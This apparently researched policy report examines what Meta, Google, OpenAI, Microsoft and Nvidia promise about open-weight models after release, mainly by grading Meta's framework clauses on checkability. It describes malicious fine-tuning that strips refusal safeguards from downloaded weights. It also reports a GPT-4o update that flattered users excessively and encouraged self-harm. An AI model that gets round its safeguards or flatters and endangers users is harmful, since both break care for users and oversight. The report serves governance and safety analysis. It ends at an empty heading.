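# What open-weight AI developers promise to do after release: monitoring, reassessment and response clauses at Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia

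## What can a developer promise about a model it cannot take back, and what makes a promise checkable?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines weights as the numbers that determine how the model generates its outputs. Developers of most open-weight models withhold the training data and training pipeline, so the common label "open source" overstates how open these models are, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety social enterprise, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

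Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia have all released open-weight models, including the Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss, Phi and Nemotron families. Each company has also published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In these frameworks and in the documents that accompany individual models, the companies describe what they do after release.

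A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Any promise about the time after release therefore has to concern something other than control of those copies. What the company can promise depends on what control it loses when someone downloads the model.

### What a download takes away

A hosted version of a model runs on a company's own servers. Users reach it through a website or an API (a channel through which their software sends requests), and every request passes through the company's machines. The company can therefore keep logs and search them for abuse, ban accounts, place a filter between users and the model, and replace the model with a corrected one overnight. As a last resort, it can shut the system down entirely, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)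 notes.

Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own computer or a rented one. The developer doesn't receive their requests, so it has no log to read and no account to close. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs. A developer can publish them with the weights, but users can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes.

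The remaining safeguard is whatever training has built into the weights themselves, above all the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Every copy of the model includes it, but someone who wants to remove it can do so fairly quickly. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a fairly small set of new examples. When testers or attackers use it to bring out a model's most harmful capabilities, it is called malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences added after the main training run withstand only several hundred steps of such fine-tuning when people other than their inventors attack them. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better, but a developer has to do that before training the model, so it cannot fix a problem found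 later.

The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everybody, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users adopt it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of models. The GPT-4o case also shows why anyone would want promises about the period after release, because the developer missed the defect and it came to light in use.

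Companies often offer both forms of access to the same model, releasing the weights for download and selling access on their own cloud. The promise "we monitor for misuse" may then be true of the hosted version but not of any downloaded copy. Readers cannot tell which version the company means unless it specifies.

### Watching, reassessing, responding

The developer of an open-weight model can still do some of the things a hosting company does, because they don't require control of the copies, and can do weaker versions of some others. It helps to sort promises by what the developer commits to do.

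A monitoring clause is a promise to watch for misuse, incidents or new capabilities after release. The developer has no logs from downloaded copies, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues name three sources: abuse patterns on comparable hosted models, which can indicate what people attempt with downloaded ones; modified versions that users post in public; and warnings about incidents that companies share with each other. Casper and colleagues also list user feedback and incident-reporting systems. A developer can also build a watermark or fingerprint into the weights to recognise models derived from them later, though a determined user can often remove it.

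Tse and colleagues concede that these techniques leave the visibility gap open and can only reveal classes of misuse. A group that runs a private copy on its own hardware and publishes nothing would leave no trace in any of these channels. The methods are also new, even for hosted systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment and heard repeated calls for guidance on basics such as field studies and incident monitoring. A company can therefore keep a modest promise to monitor a few named channels, but nobody knows how to fulfil a general promise to monitor how people use its open weights.

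A reassessment clause is a promise to repeat or update a risk assessment after release. The developer can keep this promise without observing the copies people have downloaded, because it still has an identical copy that it can test again at any time. It is less obvious why a second test might give a different result, since the weights have not changed.

A released model's residual risk, the risk that its developer judges to remain after safeguards, can rise or fall even though the weights stay the same. Users connect the model to search tools and to software that lets it act in many steps, and they find better ways to fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when its prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. The standard of comparison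 also changes. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of the tools and models people already have, and this tends to shrink as other developers catch up. An assessment from release day therefore gradually becomes outdated.

Tse and colleagues recommend reassessing the affected components after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or release mode. Developers make most of these changes while building a new version. Only changes in tool use and agent capabilities clearly apply to weights that are already released, so the list gives limited help with older models.

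Outsiders can run their own tests on open-weight models, which is an advantage over closed ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Developers can read such results, and the public can compare them with the developer's own findings, but they do not show whether the developer ever reassessed the model. A retest also has the weaknesses of the first test, which was limited for most open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 37 model families met all the approaches it proposes.

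A response clause is a promise to act on what the developer finds. The developer might correct a published report, warn users, end a licence, take down the official download or issue a repaired version. Taking down the download makes a model harder to get, but copies survive on other sites and private disks. A repaired version helps only those who install it, and people who intend harm have reason to keep the old one. For a model that proves unacceptably dangerous only after release, Tse and colleagues see no remedy that the developer itself can apply. They look instead to the wider ecosystem, which in practice means hosting platforms and the companies that build on the model. The developer keeps full control over its next model. It can hold back the weights, filter the training data differently or test for the problem it missed, and a promise to do so is probably the most dependable response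 clause that open weights allow.

A company can adopt one of these clauses without the others. If it has a monitoring clause but no response clause, it could record many incidents over several years, act on none of them, and break no promise.

### Where the clauses stand and whom they bind

Four sorts of document carry statements about the time after release, and they do not all bind the same party.

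Developers make commitments in their safety frameworks, normally for a range of present and future models. A framework applies only to the models it defines as covered, and companies tend to base that definition on their most capable systems. An open-weight model that is smaller than the company's flagship may fall outside the definition, in which case none of the framework's commitments apply to it. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach duties to them.

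A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them. Cards are mostly descriptive, but when a developer does put a promise in one, it is clear that the promise covers that model.

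The licence and the usage policy regulate what users do rather than what the developer does. A licence sets the legal terms for copying, changing and passing on the weights. A usage policy lists the uses that the developer forbids. Chae and colleagues found a usage policy for 106 of the 500 models, and they doubt that many of these policies would hold up in court. American judges have been sceptical of terms that users can find through a link but never accept. A usage policy may also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences that together cover 286 of the 500 models, grant broad rights to use and redistribute, and Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for restrictions on use. Some developers avoid this conflict by writing their own licence that includes the usage policy, as Meta did for Llama.

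Even a well-drafted prohibition can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for military purposes even though Meta's terms explicitly prohibited it.

A licence therefore contains little about what the developer owes. If the company reserves the right to terminate the licence of anyone who misuses the model, it gains a power that it can leave unused without breaking the clause. The clause becomes a promise about the company's own conduct only if the company also says it will look for violations or act on those people report.

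### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

The frameworks have a common origin in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary undertakings by AI companies that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the sixteen original signatories. Nvidia joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that day.

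*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, contains several commitments that bear on released models. Signatories commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". That presumably includes the years after release, but the only stages the text names are before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Signatories also commit to setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitoring how close a model is to crossing them. They will have processes to assess and monitor whether their mitigations are adequate, and to identify further ones where needed to keep risks below the thresholds. They will be publicly transparent about how they do this, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. If they change their approach,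 they will publish the change and the reasons for it.

Together, these passages contain the beginnings of a monitoring clause and a reassessment clause, and the search for further mitigations hints at a response clause. None of them is adapted to open weights. The word "weights" occurs twice, both times in a passage about keeping unreleased weights secure. The commitment to add mitigations whenever risks approach a threshold makes sense for a hosted model but is hard to carry out for one that others have downloaded. The text also applies only to frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Many open-weight models don't meet that definition even when they are released.

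One undertaking in the text had a deadline. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Anyone can check whether a company has done so. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a framework for each of the five companies: Meta's Frontier AI Framework (the second version is called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment. It also names six signatories that had published none when METR compiled it. No comparable list exists for the undertaking to monitor the adequacy of mitigations, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one, because the signatories never agreed on what record of their monitoring others would be able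 to see.

### Six questions to put to a clause

A promise by one of the five companies is checkable, as the term is used here, if an outsider could show from public evidence that the company broke it. This depends on the promise's wording, so a reader can judge it before anyone knows how the company behaved.

Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, offers a way into the wording. For *Silent Revision* he traced 710 commitments through successive versions of safety frameworks, and he needed a rule for when a change in a commitment is more than cosmetic. His answer was that it must alter the scope, the threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence. Each of these is a way for the same commitment to bind more or less tightly. With the strength of the obligation set aside for a separate check, and a deadline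 added, they turn into six questions for any clause about released models:

1. Who acts?
2. What do they watch or test?
3. What is the trigger, that is, the event or date that obliges them to act?
4. What action follows?
5. By when?
6. What public trace does the action leave, such as a dated report or an entry in a change log?

Each answer is graded specified if two readers who had only the text would give the same answer, partly specified if the text narrows the answer but leaves an important choice to the company, and absent if the text gives no basis for an answer. Zhu follows a legal drafting convention under which a list after "including" sets a minimum, so the commitment covers every named item, whereas a list after "for example" only illustrates. A company that says it will review sources "including user reports and published research" therefore has to review both.

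The deadline deserves its own line because people keep copying the model while the developer deliberates. The trigger is most often what makes an otherwise precise clause impossible to check. Outsiders can see when a date arrives or a new model is released, but a trigger such as "if we become aware of a serious risk" depends on what happens inside the company. If the company does nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it ignored the risk or never became aware of one. The public trace matters most. A company could promise that a named committee will review each released model every March and report to the chief executive within thirty days. That promise would specify nearly everything except a public trace, so nobody outside the company could tell if a review was missed.

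Two checks go with these questions. The first is whether the clause extends to open weights and whether the model in question is a covered model. The second is how strongly the verb commits the developer. Zhu ranks "will", "must" and statements of present practice highest, followed by "aim to" and "intend to", then "may" and "could". A small change in wording can weaken a commitment. In one of his examples, a company first said that testing will update its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe enough), but a later version said such cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". In another, Google DeepMind first listed what its monitoring after release draws on, but version 3.0 of its framework kept only the phrase "post-market monitoring".

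Changes of this kind are why a quotation from a framework means little without its version and date. Companies do explain their revisions, but incompletely. Zhu counted how many of the material changes a reader could learn of, direction included, from the company's own account of what it had revised:

| Revision | Material changes | Identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 |
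| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 |

Nvidia is missing because Zhu had no second labelled version to compare. The exact counts are uncertain because language models did much of the coding, no second person coded independently, and coders disagreed most about how to separate vague announcements from clear ones. Not every change was a retreat, since 57 of Meta's 81 were additions. Still, the gaps are too wide for a reader to rely on a company's summary of its own revisions. A version number alone may not show whether the text has changed either, since Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with changed text at the same address or under the same label.

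Two invented clauses show how the test works. The first is "We monitor our models and take appropriate action." The second is "Every six months after release, our safety team will rerun its release tests on the downloadable weights of Model X and publish the results."

| | First invented clause | Second invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Partly specified: the company, but no team or office | Specified: the safety team |
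| What do they watch or test? | Absent: no type of misuse, incident or capability | Specified: the weights of Model X, with the tests from release |
| What is the trigger? | Absent | Specified: the calendar |
| What action follows? | Absent: "appropriate" could mean anything | Partly specified: a retest, with no word on a bad result |
| By when? | Absent | Specified: every six months |
| What public trace? | Absent | Specified: the published results |
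| Open weights and this model? | Unclear | Yes |
| Verb | Present practice, top rank | "Will", top rank |

"We monitor" in the first clause is as firm as the verb in the second, but it commits the company to almost nothing. A single employee who reads news about the company's models might be enough to keep the promise. To show a breach, an outsider would have to prove that the company did no monitoring, or that its action was inappropriate by a standard the company never stated.

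An outsider can check whether the company has met the deadline in the second clause. If no results have appeared seven months after release, the company has broken its promise, whatever happened internally. Because the clause refers to the tests run at release, a reader can also compare the two sets of results to see whether a test is missing, provided the company published the first set. But the clause covers only reassessment. If the third retest found that new fine-tuning methods had made Model X substantially more dangerous than it was at release, the company could publish that finding on time, leave the model available for download, release the next model on the same terms, and still keep its promise.

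## What has Meta promised in its successive frameworks?

Meta has issued safety frameworks under three names. The earliest is the Frontier AI Framework, whose version 1.1 is dated 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). Version 2, titled *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 7 April 2026. The third name, Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, appears in Meta's post of 15 October 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*.

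In that post, Meta reports that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds its framework requires for release. Meta does not quote the framework's clauses or say whether they replace those of version 2, so the version 2 clauses may no longer be in force. Version 2 still matters because Meta used it to assess the hosted Muse Spark, in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, before releasing an open version of that model.

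### Which models count as "Frontier AI"

Version 1.1 covers Meta's "forthcoming" models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The comparison is with the whole industry, so the framework would not cover a Meta model that trailed the best competing models, however capable it was. The word "forthcoming" also excludes every Llama model that people had already downloaded by February 2025.

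In version 2 Meta replaced this definition with two tests, and a model that passes either one counts as "Frontier AI". A model passes the first if Meta used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including fine-tuning. The second test covers capability in three risk areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. A model passes this test if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in any of these areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also passes if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without mitigations.

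This widens coverage at the top of Meta's range. On the natural reading, a new flagship no longer has to match competitors' models to count as frontier and only has to beat Meta's own earlier ones. Small open-weight models are less likely to be covered. In August 2026 Meta opened Muse Glimmer, which *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes as a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer. Such a model will rarely outperform its maker's larger models or take that much computation to train, so it would normally count as frontier only if Meta had already judged a comparable model dangerous.

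Meta decides internally whether a model meets the definition of a covered model, and version 2 does not require it to announce that a model falls outside it. A covered model comes with what Meta calls a preparedness report, which describes the risk tests and the reasoning behind the release. If Meta releases a model without one, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke its promise or decided that the model was not covered.

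The definition is also limited to models that Meta is "developing for deployment". Meta introduced preparedness reports only in version 2, so it has no such reports to update for the older open-weight Llama models.

In Section 3.3.1, on modified models, Meta presumes that minor changes, such as light fine-tuning or an added tool, leave a model at the same risk level and subject to at least equivalent mitigations. It does not specify whose changes it means. Meta can hold its own engineers to this rule, but it cannot impose mitigations on a copy that someone outside the company fine-tunes on their own hardware.

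### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Both versions sort covered models into three risk levels and prescribe a measure for each. They define a "threat scenario" as a description of how a catastrophe could happen, such as a small group of moderately skilled people completing the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
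| Critical: condition | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Critical: measure | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High: condition | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
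| High: measure | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate: measure | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta changed its labels in a way that looks like a retreat, but it changed the text under them less. Version 1.1 already followed "Do not release" with an instruction to mitigate the risk to moderate, so a high-risk model could be released under either version once its risk was reduced. Version 2 adds that the mitigations must be defined, implemented and validated before release.

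Meta also changed the condition for the critical level. A model previously had to be "uniquely enabling", which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in an outcome. It now has to "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. The new condition is easier to meet, so more models should reach the critical level. The change at the high level is smaller than Meta's change log implies, because version 1.1 already set that level at "significant uplift".

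Version 2 makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Meta has broken its commitments. If Meta had rated a finished model high risk under version 1.1 and released it anyway, the breach would have been obvious. Now outsiders have to judge whether Meta's mitigations actually reduced the risk. Meta does promise more information for that judgement. Its preparedness reports will give the risk level before mitigation, the evidence for the residual risk afterwards, and the reasons for the deployment decision, though Meta may redact trade secrets.

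This judgement is hardest for open-weight models, because the main mitigation is training the model to refuse. In section 4.2 Meta writes that for such releases it "would additionally consider" adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Casper and colleagues estimate that refusals rarely survive much of that training. A strict reading of the section would therefore keep most high-risk models closed.

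Yet Meta's sample standard for biological risk is a refusal rate. On BioTIER, a test about information that could support biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta does not say whether those attacks include fine-tuning. If they don't, a model could meet the standard on release day even though anyone willing to fine-tune it could remove its refusals.

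In Section 4.2, Meta also writes that once a model reaches one of the operational thresholds, mitigations "would be required throughout the model lifecycle". Meta cannot fully meet this requirement after an open release because it cannot ensure that mitigations stay in place on downloaded copies, but it makes no exception for them.

### What the first framework offered after release

Most of what Meta wrote about released models is in the last pages of version 1.1 of its framework. In section 5.1, Meta wrote that it needed to observe models in their deployed context and follow changes in the wider AI ecosystem. It would use these observations to judge whether its mitigations for deployed models were adequate and to update the framework. Meta also wrote that it "may choose to reevaluate" some of these models under a revised framework.

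This clause permits Meta to reassess models, which it could have done anyway, but does not require it to, so Meta cannot breach it. Meta kept the sentence in version 2. A stricter framework can therefore take effect while every model already released keeps its rating under the old one.

Meta is more candid in Section 5.2 of version 1.1, where its subjects for further research include more advanced methods for monitoring open source models after release. It had been publishing Llama weights for two years by then and still treated monitoring them as a problem that needed work. This fits what Tse and colleagues later conceded about the visibility gap.

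The matching item in version 2 is "post-deployment monitoring of models". It no longer refers to open source models, and the change log does not mention the edit. The new phrase is nominally broader, since Meta defines deployment to include open release. But Meta could now satisfy it entirely with research on its hosted products, where it has logs, without addressing the harder problem it named in 2025.

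### What version 2 adds

Version 2 contains six passages that concern models after release. The table applies the previous section's questions to each passage and also shows whether it covers downloaded copies.

| Clause in version 2 | Who acts? | What do they watch or test? | What is the trigger? | What action follows? | By when? | What public trace? | Reaches downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
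| Report updates (2.2.2) | Specified | Partly | Partly | Specified | Partly | Specified | Yes |
| Incident response (2.3.2) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Incidents from other models (2.1.3) | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Yes, indirectly |
| Cyber monitoring (4.2.1) | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No |
| Monitoring of chemical and biological safeguards (4.2.2) | Specified | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | On paper |
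| Framework updates (5.1) | Specified | Partly | Specified | Specified | Specified | Specified | Indirectly |

Meta does best at specifying who acts. In section 2.3, it makes a Director of Alignment and Risk, under a Chief AI Officer, responsible for risk assessment, mitigation, preparedness reports and framework updates. Version 1.1 mentioned only "a leadership team".

**Report updates.** Meta will update a preparedness report "promptly" when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier risk assessment. Its two examples are the model's involvement in a major incident and a deployment with more affordances than before, such as a move from closed to open release. This is the document's most useful clause for open weights. A model that Meta first hosts and later opens may be no more capable than it was, so it might not count as a new frontier model. But the move to open release is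 public and dated, so outsiders can see whether an updated report follows.

The incident example is much looser. Meta does not define "major", and both examples follow the words "for example", so they only illustrate the duty. Meta also decides whether an event has "materially" altered its assessment. If people used a fine-tuned copy of a Meta model in a serious cyberattack, Meta could say that it had already assumed such fine-tuning when it assessed the model, and leave the report unchanged. The clause doesn't require Meta to say so publicly. If Meta does update the report, the clause doesn't require it to do anything else, such as warn users or change the next release.

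A related rule in section 2.2.1 requires a new report when Meta releases an existing model with significant changes that materially increase its capabilities, such as new tools or software that lets it work in many steps. Users of open weights make such additions themselves, and because their work does not count as a release by Meta, it could require a new report only under the general test of changed circumstances. To prepare for these additions, Meta promises that when it considers publishing weights, it will first train the model further in the relevant domains to find the upper limit of what it can do. It also tries to allow for tools in the "current ecosystem". Those tools keep changing after the test, and the framework sets no date for testing again.

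Meta's preparedness reports will include evidence of risks observed in any deployment before publication. If Meta hosts a model first, the report could show the public, before the weights are released, what people tried to do with it while Meta could still see their requests. Those requests are the first of the indirect sources that Tse and colleagues recommend.

**Incident response.** Meta maintains a "comprehensive global incident response program", which identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate". External sources could include reports about downloaded models. Meta does not define an incident, explain what makes one critical, or name who receives the report, a gap that California's law partly fills. Both an excellent programme and a token one would fit this wording, and the public could not tell them apart.

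**Incidents from other models.** Before each deployment, Meta assesses the residual risk, including evaluations and reported incidents from "other relevant models". Version 1.1 had no such input. The clause matters because Meta cannot recall a model once its weights are public, but it can still hold back a later one. If attackers found an easy way to strip the safeguards from one Meta model, Meta would have to consider that before releasing a relevant successor. The framework makes clear when the assessment must happen, but not which models are relevant or what the assessors must conclude. The next preparedness report should include part of the reasoning, but Meta does not promise to list the incidents it considered.

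**Cyber monitoring.** Meta promises to watch for malicious cyber use and for breaches of its mitigations "across our products". The framework defines a closed release as one that puts a model into Meta products without making the weights available, and an open release as one that gives the weights to outsiders. Downloaded copies are therefore not Meta products in any ordinary sense, so the monitoring does not cover them. Meta also promises to re-evaluate a model with strong cyber capabilities using the protections available for its deployment. Its examples are conversation filters, rate limits, identity controls and logging, all of which depend on someone running the model as a service.

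**Monitoring of safeguards.** For chemical and biological risks, Meta writes that after deployment it will continue to monitor how well its mitigations work and develop additional ones. Deployment includes open release, so this clause nominally covers open weights, though Meta warns elsewhere that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment. Meta could monitor its mitigations without observing users by testing each new attack on its own copy of the weights. But the clause sets no schedule and doesn't require Meta to publish the results.

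**Framework updates.** Meta promises to update the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Counting from 7 April 2026, a new version is due by 7 April 2027, and anyone can check whether it appears. Section 1.1 makes the commitment slightly less clear, because there Meta undertakes to *review* the framework annually and update it "as appropriate".

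Meta promises to record a justification for each update in its change log. The entry for version 2 lists changes, including the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but gives no reasons for them. The list is also incomplete, as Zhu's count showed. The deadline applies to the policy, so Meta could meet it by revising the framework every April without ever retesting an open model.

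In version 2, Meta promises to "regularly assess" the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally and, as appropriate, to send summaries to the authorities. It makes no equivalent promise about models whose weights it has published. The promise of regular assessment therefore covers the models Meta controls most and could most easily switch off.

Employees might notice breaches that outsiders cannot. Section 2.3.1 describes a protocol, still under development in April 2026, for staff to report non-compliance with the framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, and two of these three run the process that an employee would be complaining about.

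### Does Meta promise to use what outsiders find?

Meta argues that openness improves safety mainly because it lets other people test the models. In version 1.1, it wrote that open release promotes accountability, helps it work with outside experts on its own evaluations, and allows the wider community to assess its models independently. It expected this to improve its models and the science of risk evaluation. It also said it intended to keep releasing models openly.

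By the following summer, Meta sounded less certain about that intention. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) reported the warning from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and linked it to the risks of superintelligence. Version 2 omits the intention to continue open releases. In it, Meta still argues that the community can inspect open models and that this outside assessment will improve risk evaluation "more generally", but no longer mentions accountability or better Meta models as results.

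The argument has merit because independent testers can run experiments on open weights that no hosted service would allow, including malicious fine-tuning, and can publish the results without Meta's permission. They can also catch errors in Meta's own tests. But they get the weights when everyone else does. If they find that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, it is too late to keep that model out of circulation, and the value of the finding depends largely on what Meta does next.

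Several clauses in version 2 could lead Meta to consider in its decisions outside evidence that it underestimated a model's abilities. The incident programme draws on external sources, threat modelling draws on user feedback and published literature, and Meta tracks technical developments through contact with academics and civil society. A sufficiently alarming result might also count as a change in circumstances that requires Meta to update its report. But version 2 does not require Meta to acknowledge an outside finding, repeat the experiment, or explain why it disagrees.

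In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg returns to the benefits of wide distribution. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes its argument that widely deployed open source systems have proven more secure because more people find the flaws, harden the systems and upgrade to the latest version. Open source software often does improve this way, but the argument applies only partly to model weights, since someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no wish to upgrade.

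### Licences and reporting channels

Meta's licences give it one more way to respond to misuse. The Llama 4 Community License, effective 5 April 2025, requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. Prohibited uses include weapons development, military use and the creation of malware. If a user breaches the licence, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it.

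The policy also lists separate channels for reporting problems with the model, risky output, security bugs, and violations of the policy itself, the last through a dedicated email address. These channels are the closest thing in Meta's documents to a system for monitoring downloaded models, because they rely on the public to notice problems rather than on logs. But Meta does not promise to answer a report, investigate it within a set time, or publish how many reports it received and how many licences it ended.

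The newer models have different terms. Chan reports a "permissive" open source licence for Muse Glimmer, a type that usually places few restrictions on use. For Muse Spark Open, Meta uses its own Muse Model License, which it describes as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. That description covers payment, but Meta's announcement does not mention forbidden uses or a place to report them.

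According to the announcement, companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host Muse Spark Open on their own platforms. They can see requests to the model that Meta cannot, so a reporting duty might have been useful. In version 2, Meta does not commit to collecting information about misuse from such companies, although the phrase "external sources" in the incident clause would certainly allow it.

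### Who approves the release criteria?

In his August essay, Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The technology newsletter Sources describes the body as a new, independent committee of the board and calls the review an audit.

Under version 2 of Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a model for deployment, and both officials also run the assessment. The board has only general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. A committee that sets the criteria and checks the results would separate those who want to release a model from those who define when it is safe to release. The committee's independence is open to question because Meta remains a founder-controlled company,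 as Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) notes.

On the six questions, the promise names an actor and two tasks. Axios reports no deadline for the review, no duty to publish it, and no consequence for a release that fails. Of these omissions, the last matters most for open-weight models. If the committee finds that a model missed the criteria after its weights are available for download, Meta cannot undo the release, but an earlier review could still stop it. Meta said in its October announcement that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release, but did not say whether a board committee had approved those thresholds or checked the result.

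The essay also contains a response clause of sorts for biological and chemical risks. PPC Land quotes Zuckerberg as writing that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", then "we should adjust our strategy", and points out that he specifies no threshold, monitoring mechanism or decision procedure. A larger problem is that Meta would be waiting for harmful examples to appear. Both versions of its framework single out catastrophes whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. With such harms, the first clear example may be the catastrophe itself, and by then the weights that contributed to it will be on thousands of private disks.

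## Did Meta keep to its clauses when it returned to open weights?

Nothing Meta published on its release days in 2026 shows a clear breach of its framework. This is only weak evidence that Meta complied, because the most relevant clause has no deadline and the smaller of the year's two open Muse models probably fell outside the framework.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Meta's earlier models, which anyone could download, and called it an in-house tool "at least for the moment". Six months later Meta released the weights of a model from the same family.

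| Date in 2026 | Model | Access | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Hosted, in Meta's own products | Preparedness report, dated 28 April |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted, also through an API | Evaluation report, dated 9 July |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights | Model card |
| By 13 October | Muse Wonder | Hosted | Model card, with a full report to follow "soon" |
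| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights | Model card, with a full report to follow "soon" |

The dates in the first row don't quite fit together. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post of 8 April, presents the preparedness report as part of that day's news, but the report is dated 28 April. Meta may have announced the report before finishing it, or may have replaced an earlier file with this one, as Zhu found developers doing with their frameworks. Neither would be an obvious breach, because version 2 of the framework allows for a model being in use before its report is out.

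### Llama 4 under the first framework

Meta's previous large open release, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, two months after version 1.1 of the framework. In that version, Meta had promised to apply the measure prescribed for each risk level, so publishing Llama 4's weights implied either that Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or that it did not count Llama 4 as a covered model. There were no preparedness reports yet, so outsiders had no obvious way to find out which.

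Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether Llama 4 was covered. Coverage depended on whether a model matched the most advanced ones, and Llama 4's published scores were a poor guide to that. According to Fortune, Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise some benchmark scores, and the downloadable version did worse. Anyone who trusted the scores might have thought Llama 4 was covered when Meta could fairly have said it wasn't.

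### What Meta had found in the hosted models

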